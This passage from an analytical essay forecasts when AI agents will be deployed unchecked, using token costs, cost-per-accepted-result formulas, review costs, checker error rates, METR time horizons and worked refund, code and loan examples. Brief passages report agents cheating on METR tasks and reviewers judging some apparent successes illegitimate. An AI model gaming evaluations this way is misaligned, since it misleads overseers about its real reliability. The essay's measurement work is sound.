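A forecaster who wants to know when today's performance will become cheap should use the second or third row. The last row is closer to what customers see if they stay in the same price tier and get better models over time.

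### Why the price of a token misleads

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent fixing a software problem used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. If a company moves from chat to agents while the price of a token falls tenfold, its bill per task can still rise 120-fold.

Most of those tokens are input, because the agent works in rounds and rereads the whole history in each one. Suppose every round adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 rounds the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million. Developers often charge about a tenth of the normal price for repeated text, but the input still costs about 3.5 times as much as reading everything once.

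Token use also varies between models, and it varies enough between runs that one run is a poor basis for a cost estimate. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem, on average, than GPT-5. When one model tried the same problem four times, its most expensive run typically cost twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller typical spread, a factor of 1.34, when an agent repeated a task with identical instructions.

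Spending more on tokens doesn't reliably improve an agent's work. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off in the more expensive runs, where agents often reopened and re-edited the same files. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which publishes agents' costs and token counts beside their accuracy, compared models at lower and higher reasoning settings. The higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

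The price of a token can also rise while the work gets cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much.

Customers also don't stay with the model whose price is falling. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, and found that older versions lose their share of use within each application. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. A customer who always buys the best model can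 therefore face rising bills while prices fall.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. Claude Sonnet 4 cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was used more. These comparisons are between different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so they don't show how use would change if one model's price fell. They do suggest that many customers care more about quality than about the price per token.

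Finally, a list price differs from what the work costs, just as Velodyne's list price differed from what Waymo spent on lidar. Large customers negotiate discounts, and developers can change their profit margins. The customer also pays for failed runs and for any software the agent uses. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI agents, recommends counting every cost of getting a result, including any experiments the agent runs.

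### Comparing an agent's bill with a person's wages

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated an hourly cost for AI agents. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. Ord took the cost of reaching a given horizon from a METR chart and divided it by that horizon.

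At their cheapest, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. But hourly costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that the most capable agents may be too expensive to use when they first appear.

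The high figures are probably overestimates. Ord points out that METR estimated the OpenAI models' costs from those of an older model, o1. The chart also shows the budget allowed for each task, which may be much more than an agent spends to finish a two-hour task. A larger budget can raise the measured horizon by letting the agent finish much longer tasks, so dividing that budget by the horizon overstates the hourly cost.

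The bill per task can also rise because agents are taking on larger tasks, even if the same work isn't getting more expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is bigger. An agent that costs $1 on a task that takes a person one hour and $8 on a task that takes a person eight hours is equally cheap on both, compared with the person.

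### Cost per accepted result

An hourly rate still leaves out the work of checking. The measure that includes it is the cost per accepted result:

cost per accepted result = (a + r) / p + q × D

Here a is the cost of one attempt, r is the cost of reviewing it and p is the share of attempts that pass review. The last term is the expected loss from errors that reviewers miss, where q is the share of accepted results that contain such an error and D is the average damage it does. If every attempt has the same chance of passing, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one accepted result, and the user pays for an attempt and a review each time.

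In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) divided the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, which is the same reasoning without the review or the loss. They also let a human expert do the problem wherever that was cheaper. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest, the expected cost per problem was $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini and $15.33 with the small Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama's price per token is much lower. On two-digit addition, Llama cost about one four-hundredth as much as o1.

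Suppose an attempt costs $5, a review costs $30 and half the attempts pass. An accepted result then costs $35 / 0.5, or $70, leaving out the loss from missed errors.

| Change | Attempt | Review | Success | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $30 | 50% | $70 |
| Model price falls 100-fold | $0.05 | $30 | 50% | $60 |
| Success rises | $5 | $30 | 90% | $39 |
| Review takes half as long | $5 | $15 | 50% | $40 |

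Cutting the model's price by 99 per cent saves $10, while raising the success rate to 90 per cent at the old price saves $31. A price cut can save at most a / (a + r) of the original cost, which is one-seventh here.

Missed errors can cancel the saving from a cheaper model. If 2 per cent of accepted results contain an error that costs $1,000, the expected loss is $20 per accepted result and the total cost is $90. If a model at a hundredth of the price makes subtler mistakes, and 3 per cent of accepted results contain one, the expected loss rises to $30 and the total is again $90.

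METR notes that going from 95 to 100 per cent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45. If the user reviews every attempt, and an attempt and its review together cost $35, the formula gives a saving of about $2 for the first improvement and $10 for the second. But a user who can trust every result can stop reviewing, which cuts the cost from $37 to $5. This resembles taking the safety driver out of a robotaxi. Skipping review can save money even at 95 per cent reliability, if the average error costs less than about $640.

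### Review costs in professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues measured these quantities at OpenAI in *GDPval* (2025). They gave models 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared each model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. On average, the professional's work cost $361 and the expert's review cost $86. In the table, the cost of an attempt comes from their ratios, and success means the expert preferred the model's work.

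| Model | Attempt | Success | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.07 | 12.5% | $689 |
| o4-mini | $0.29 | 29.1% | $297 |
| o3 | $0.75 | 35.2% | $246 |
| GPT-5 | $0.76 | 39.0% | $222 |

An attempt by GPT-5 cost more than ten times as much as one by GPT-4o, but an accepted result from GPT-5 cost about a third as much as one from GPT-4o. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the professional when only the attempt was counted, and 1.63 times cheaper when reviews and retries were included. With reviews and retries, GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as the professional.

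An agent beats a professional who charges H only if its success rate is above (a + r) / H. That threshold is 24.0 per cent at GPT-5's price and would be 23.8 per cent if the model were free, so the model's price had almost no effect on whether it was worth using.

These figures probably make the models look too expensive compared with the professional in some ways. Later models should win more often than GPT-5, and at an 80 per cent success rate the cost would be $108. Experts rated much of the GPT-5 work that lost as acceptable, and the comparison doesn't include the cost of reviewing the professional's work. But the calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3 per cent of the ratings of GPT-5's failures. If one accepted result in 200 contained an error that cost $50,000, the expected loss would be $250 per accepted result, more than the cost of all the attempts and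 reviews.

Cheaper models could reduce the cost of review by doing some of it. An automatic grader agreed with the human experts 66 per cent of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with one another (71 per cent). But it was less reliable on some kinds of task, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

Falling prices can also raise success rates, because the same budget buys a stronger model or more attempts. This is the best reason to watch model prices even when review makes up most of the cost. The forecaster should track the success rate at a fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the benchmark was held fixed as when it was not.

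### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Suppose instead that an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50 per cent, but retrying never helps. If the user gives up after three failures, each solvable task costs $35 and each unsolvable one $105, so an accepted result costs $140 instead of the $70 the formula gives.

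Real failures cluster in this way. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, all eight models failed on the same 100 of the 500 problems. If failures had been independent and each model had solved only half the problems, all eight would have failed on about two. The models also used more tokens on the problems that none of them solved, apparently because they couldn't recognize when to stop. Forecasters should therefore measure success separately for each kind of task and include the cost of having a person finish what the agent can't.

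Model prices matter much more when software can check the result. If a 10-cent test replaces the $30 human review in the worked example, an accepted result costs $10.20, and cutting the model's price a hundredfold lowers that to 30 cents. A cheap model can then be the better choice even if it usually fails. At 1 cent an attempt and a 2 per cent success rate, it would need 50 attempts on average to find a correct answer, at a cost of 50 cents plus the checks. If a person reviewed every attempt for $30, the same answer would cost about $1,500.

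This strategy needs a very accurate checker. Proof checkers are accurate enough, but *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns that software tests can pass faulty code and reject correct code. If a checker passes a fraction e of wrong answers and every correct one, and a share s of attempts are correct, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

q = (1 − s)e / [s + (1 − s)e]

| Attempts that are correct | Accepted answers that are wrong, if the checker passes 1% of wrong ones |
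|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

An answer that passes only after many failures is therefore suspect. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found more false passes on problems that had needed more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) added a penalty for faulty code that passes its tests, and found that further attempts soon did more harm than good. Models solve easy tasks early, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where false passes are more common. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring the checker's errors before deciding how many attempts to make.

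### Where falling prices open new uses

We can apply the test used for robotaxi hardware here too, by setting the model's price to zero and seeing whether any decision changes. The last two rows are invented.

| Work | Attempt | Review | Success | Cost per accepted result | With a free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work by GPT-5 | $0.76 | $86 | 39% | $222 | $221 |
| The worked example | $5 | $30 | 50% | $70 | $60 |
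| Code with automatic tests | $5 | $0.10 | 50% | $10.20 | $0.20 |
| A task at the limit of a new model's ability | $3,000 | $100 | 50% | $6,200 | $200 |

Cheaper models make new uses practical in the last two rows. Work that software can check includes code with good tests, formal proofs, and designs that a simulator can score. With each price cut, users can afford more attempts and take on problems that weren't worth the money before.

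The last row covers abilities that are very expensive when they first appear. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task when its o3 model attempted ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at a high reasoning setting. If the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it will be $30 to $120 a task after two years. Price can delay the use of such an ability for a year or two if the model is already reliable enough and reviewing its work is cheap by comparison.

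Falling prices also make it worthwhile to use models for bulk work that nobody reviews, such as sorting messages or pulling dates out of documents. Suppose a model charges 2 cents to sort a customer's message and gets 5 per cent wrong, and each mistake costs the company 20 cents. The total cost averages 3 cents a message, which is too much if sorting it is worth only 2 cents to the company. If the model's price falls tenfold, the total drops to 1.2 cents, and the company can start sorting every message it receives. Customers on OpenRouter already use cheap models for this kind of high-volume work and still use expensive ones where mistakes cost more.

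## Forecasting when AI agents will be deployed

For most work that software can't check, an agent saves little money until the user can stop checking its output. Forecasts of agent deployment should therefore consider reliability before price.

1. Name the task, the customer and the milestone.
2. Work out how reliable the agent must be before that customer would let it work unchecked.
3. Project when agents will be that reliable at that task.
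4. Add the time needed to gather evidence and get permission.
5. Use the cost per accepted result to forecast how widely agents will then spread.

The reliability a customer needs depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a person does the task at cost h and makes a serious mistake in a share m of cases. The agent costs a, and each mistake costs D on average. The unchecked agent is cheaper once its failure rate is below

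m + (h − a) / D

In a hypothetical example, an online shop pays staff $6 to handle each refund request, and they get 2 per cent wrong. An agent costs 50 cents a request, and each wrong decision costs the shop $200 in fraud or lost business. The agent saves money if it gets less than 4.75 per cent of requests wrong. If the agent's price fell to 5 cents, that limit would rise only to 4.98 per cent. If the shop instead gave the agent only small refunds, where a mistake costs $40, the limit would rise to almost 16 per cent.

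### Task length as a measure of reliability

METR's time horizons are the best public data for projecting reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model succeeds at it half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating success to human time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

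METR published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A year earlier, the longest tasks models could complete took a person about five hours.

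The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single value. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human task times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error shifts a predicted date by only about five months.

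Cheating can distort the estimate more. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That gap equals about 18 months of progress, and METR considered neither number a sound measurement.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that in March 2025 they were about 50 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or web pages than in other domains. They also grew at different rates, doubling about every 3 months in contest mathematics but every 20 months for Tesla's driving system. Waymo's miles per disengagement grew at a similar pace, doubling about every 26 months between 2016 and 2019. A forecaster who applied the software trend to driving would therefore expect progress five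 or six times too fast.

### From half the time to 99 per cent

Few customers would leave an agent unchecked if it failed half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from horizons at lower success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time at one hour succeeds a quarter of the time at two. The horizon for any success rate p follows from the 50% horizon:

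T(p) / T(50%) = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For p = 0.99 the ratio is 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent with a 69-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of an hour or less. Because 69 is about 6.1 doublings, agents would reach 99 per cent reliability at a given task length 24 months after reaching 50 per cent if horizons double every four months, and 43 months after if they double every seven.

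The model predicts that the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, which can be tested against METR's data. Metavert lists both horizons for six AI models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
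| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

All six gaps are larger than the model predicts. Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that agents are more likely to fail early in a task than later. Hamilton's version of the model raises the ratio above to the power 1/k, where k is about 0.6 for AI agents and a k of 1 gives the original model. It predicts an 80% horizon 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the gaps in the table.

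The correction makes high reliability look further away.

| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate: 50% horizon must be | Wait, at 4 or 7 months per doubling | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6): 50% horizon must be | Wait, at 4 or 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 times the task | 7 or 11 months | 6.6 times the task | 11 or 19 months |
| 90% | 6.6 times | 11 or 19 months | 23 times | 18 or 32 months |
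| 99% | 69 times | 24 or 43 months | 1,160 times | 41 or 71 months |
| 99.9% | 693 times | 38 or 66 months | 54,000 times | 63 or 110 months |

The 99% figures in both columns could be far off. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. The 99% horizon could therefore rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes, then much more slowly.

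A 50 per cent average can also hide tasks that an agent does reliably. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks about as long as its time horizon, which was a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a customer can tell in advance which tasks belong to the reliable third, it can deploy the agent on those tasks years before the average reaches 99 per cent. Robotaxi companies did much the same when they opened in easy operating domains.

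### Reliability at work

METR's main suite favours agents because its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI measured how often agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of these tasks that agents completed without human help.

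| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The original half-life model fails here too. Given a 46 per cent success rate at one task length, it predicts 21 per cent at twice that length, but the actual rate was 35 per cent. Fitting Hamilton's curve to the two October figures gives a k of about 0.44 and a 50 per cent horizon of 2.2 hours. The 50 per cent horizon for March is about 35 minutes. The horizon at OpenAI therefore doubled every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's pace, but in October it was still about 18 times shorter than the horizon of a working week in METR's tests. At four months per doubling, real work was about 17 months behind the benchmark.

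These are rough estimates from two success rates a month, and they may understate progress if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more pessimistic. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes (the curve fitted here gives 10) and finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations imply. However, the horizons he uses for comparison were inferred from a general capability index, not measured directly by METR. He also addresses the objection that staff give agents some impossible tasks, which would limit the highest possible success rate to 90% if a tenth of the tasks were impossible.

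Extending the October curve to a 99 per cent success rate gives a task length of less than a second. That is useless as a forecast, but it suggests that many failures have little to do with length. The kind of work matters more. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, so a forecast based on the average would be badly wrong for either job.

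Work that needs judgment is harder still. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI describes giving six recent models tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

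Models can also be unreliable on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) gave models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on one try, but averaged 86 per cent when a question counted as right only if they answered it correctly every time, across repeats and small changes of wording. A customer who tested an agent once on each case would therefore overestimate its reliability.

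These results are a reason to read deployment claims closely. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But engineers still direct and review the work, so much of it is like a robotaxi with a safety driver. Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, also under human supervision.

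OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they received. Both statements can be true because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably.

### Three forecasts

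The costs in the cases below are invented, and the horizons are borrowed from elsewhere where no direct measurement exists. The milestone in each case is the first time an ordinary company lets an agent do the task without anyone checking each result.

**Code with automatic tests.** A company wants agents to make one-hour changes to its software and release them without anyone reading them. It will accept faults in 1 of every 100 released changes. If its tests catch 95 per cent of faulty changes, the agent needs to get only 83 per cent of its attempts right, by the formula for imperfect checkers. Without tests, it would need to get 99 per cent right.

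Each refund request at the online shop takes a person ten minutes, and the agent must be right 95 per cent of the time. Nobody has published a time horizon for this work. If it is as hard for agents as operating a computer was in METR's 2025 comparison, the horizon is a fiftieth of a 40-hour week, or 48 minutes.

A lender wants an agent to approve or refuse personal loans that take a person an hour to assess. A loan officer costs $60 a case and the agent $10. Loan officers make mistakes in 0.5 per cent of cases, and a mistake costs $10,000 on average. Including mistakes, a loan officer therefore costs $110 a case, and the agent must be 99 per cent reliable to match that.

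| | Tested code | Refunds | Loan decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Reliability needed | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% horizon in late 2026 | 2.2 hours (OpenAI's work) | 48 minutes (assumed) | 2.2 hours (assumed) |
| 50% horizon needed | 3.7–8.9 hours | 2.3–13 hours | 69–1,160 hours |
| Wait, at 4 months per doubling | 3–8 months | 6–16 months | 20–36 months |
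| Wait, at 7 months per doubling | 5–14 months | 10–28 months | 35–63 months |
| Evidence and permission | Weeks | 1–2 months | 18–24 months |

The lower figure in each range assumes a constant failure rate and the higher one assumes that k is 0.6.

For code, the forecast is that agents will be deployed on the mixed work of a real company during 2027. Deployment is already feasible for clean, self-contained changes, because METR's 40-hour horizon is far above the 8.9 hours needed. The tests are the weak point, because if they caught only 80 per cent of faulty changes, the agent would have to be right 95 per cent of the time. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes illegitimate, so a company should trust its tests less on long tasks.

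Agents that handle refunds of any size are forecast to be deployed between mid-2027 and spring 2029. A company can start sooner by capping the refund amount. If each mistake costs $40, the agent needs to be only 84 per cent reliable. Agents would reach that level within four months at the faster pace, and have already reached it if the failure rate is constant. Cutting the model's price tenfold would bring the uncapped service forward by about two weeks at most.

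The shop can collect its evidence quickly by running the agent alongside its staff and comparing its decisions with theirs. A shop with 1,000 requests a day will have thousands of comparisons within a week. It needs no outside permit, so the remaining month or so is the time its managers and lawyers need to agree.

The lender's evidence arrives much more slowly. By the arithmetic RAND used for deaths, 300 decisions in a row without a mistake would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A large lender makes 300 decisions in a day, but it has to wait a year or more to see who repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. With another six to twelve months for regulators and the lender's own compliance staff, the forecast runs from late 2029 to early 2034.

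The four-year range is wide mostly because the shape of the failure curve and the doubling time are unknown. The lender could narrow it by measuring an agent's mistakes on a few thousand old applications. The lender could also let agents prepare the files now while a person signs each decision, but that would be a different milestone with an earlier date.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

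Vehicles are a poor guide to agents in several respects, and most of the differences favour faster deployment of agents. Many of an agent's errors can be reversed, such as a faulty code change or an incorrect invoice, so a company can launch an agent at a reliability that would be unacceptable in a car and learn from the failures. Other errors are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending money to a thief or revealing a customer's medical history. A forecaster should list what the agent is allowed to do and base the required reliability on the most harmful mistake it could make.

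Software also spreads faster than cars because a developer can give every customer a new model on the same day. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. That number doubled at least every 2.6 months on average, while Waymo's rides took 6.5 months to double at their fastest. But a fault in a model reaches all its users at once, much as one system fault stopped more than 100 of Baidu's cars in Wuhan.

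Developers can fix an agent quickly too, though quick fixes don't always work, as Waymo's updates for school buses and construction zones showed. Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier versions. The online shop can repeat its test in a week, but if the lender changes models every six months, it will never have a full year of repayment data for its current model.

Most office work needs no prior permit, so AI agents will often avoid the legal delays that held up drones and London's robotaxis. But companies can still be liable for their agents' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A company that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes will demand more evidence before it removes the person checking the agent's work,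 even if no regulator requires it.

The cost of supervision is the closest parallel. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 per cent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the drone example, most of the saving came from the first few aircraft added per operator, so three agents per person could already be a large gain. However, a drone flying normally needs no attention, while a person may have to read everything an agent produces. If so, the number of agents one person can supervise depends on how much they can check in a day, and faster agents won't raise it.

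### How fast use will spread after the first service

Hardware prices had little effect on when robotaxi services first opened but more effect on how many cars a company could afford, and the price of AI agents may matter in the same way. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*. A software engineer at $120 an hour, the rate Ord used in his study of agents' costs, earns $960 in an eight-hour day. Few ordinary companies would spend two and a half times that on agents for each engineer. If the cost of the same performance falls 5- to 10-fold in a year, $2,400 of use would cost $240 to $480, and many more companies could afford to use agents as OpenAI does.

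Whether they would do so is disputed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. A company has to rewrite procedures, connect old databases and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model doesn't speed up any of that. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work, which fits the results from METR and Epoch AI.

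The use of Codex offers some support for their view. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses it, but that use is lower and more uneven at other organisations, even though anyone can buy it. OpenAI's staff don't pay for it, which may explain part of the difference, and they may also be unusually well suited to the tool.

AI forecasts, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), the public and AI experts had all underestimated AI progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

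Time horizons also grew faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is at the upper edge of her range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

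Todd's evidence that AI has outpaced forecasts is weaker for deployment than for capability. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count the two companies passed that by July. Customers adopted AI faster than expected, but the forecast was wrong by months, while the FrontierMath forecast was wrong by a factor of three. Revenue can also grow because a few heavy users spend more, even if few new companies hand work over to AI.

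Because robotaxi forecasts were mostly too optimistic, forecasts for agents should be more cautious about how fast organisations will adopt a working agent. Todd's results are a good reason not to push the reliability projection back by several years as well. If the first company lets an agent issue refunds unchecked in 2027 and 1 per cent of companies soon follow, adoption must double 5.6 more times to reach half of all companies. That would take about 15 months at the rate at which Codex gained users, or three years at the fastest rate at which Waymo's rides grew. The slower rate is the safer assumption until companies publish how many refunds their agents settle alone, because giving an agent authority over payments takes a decision by management, whereas signing up for a coding tool takes minutes.
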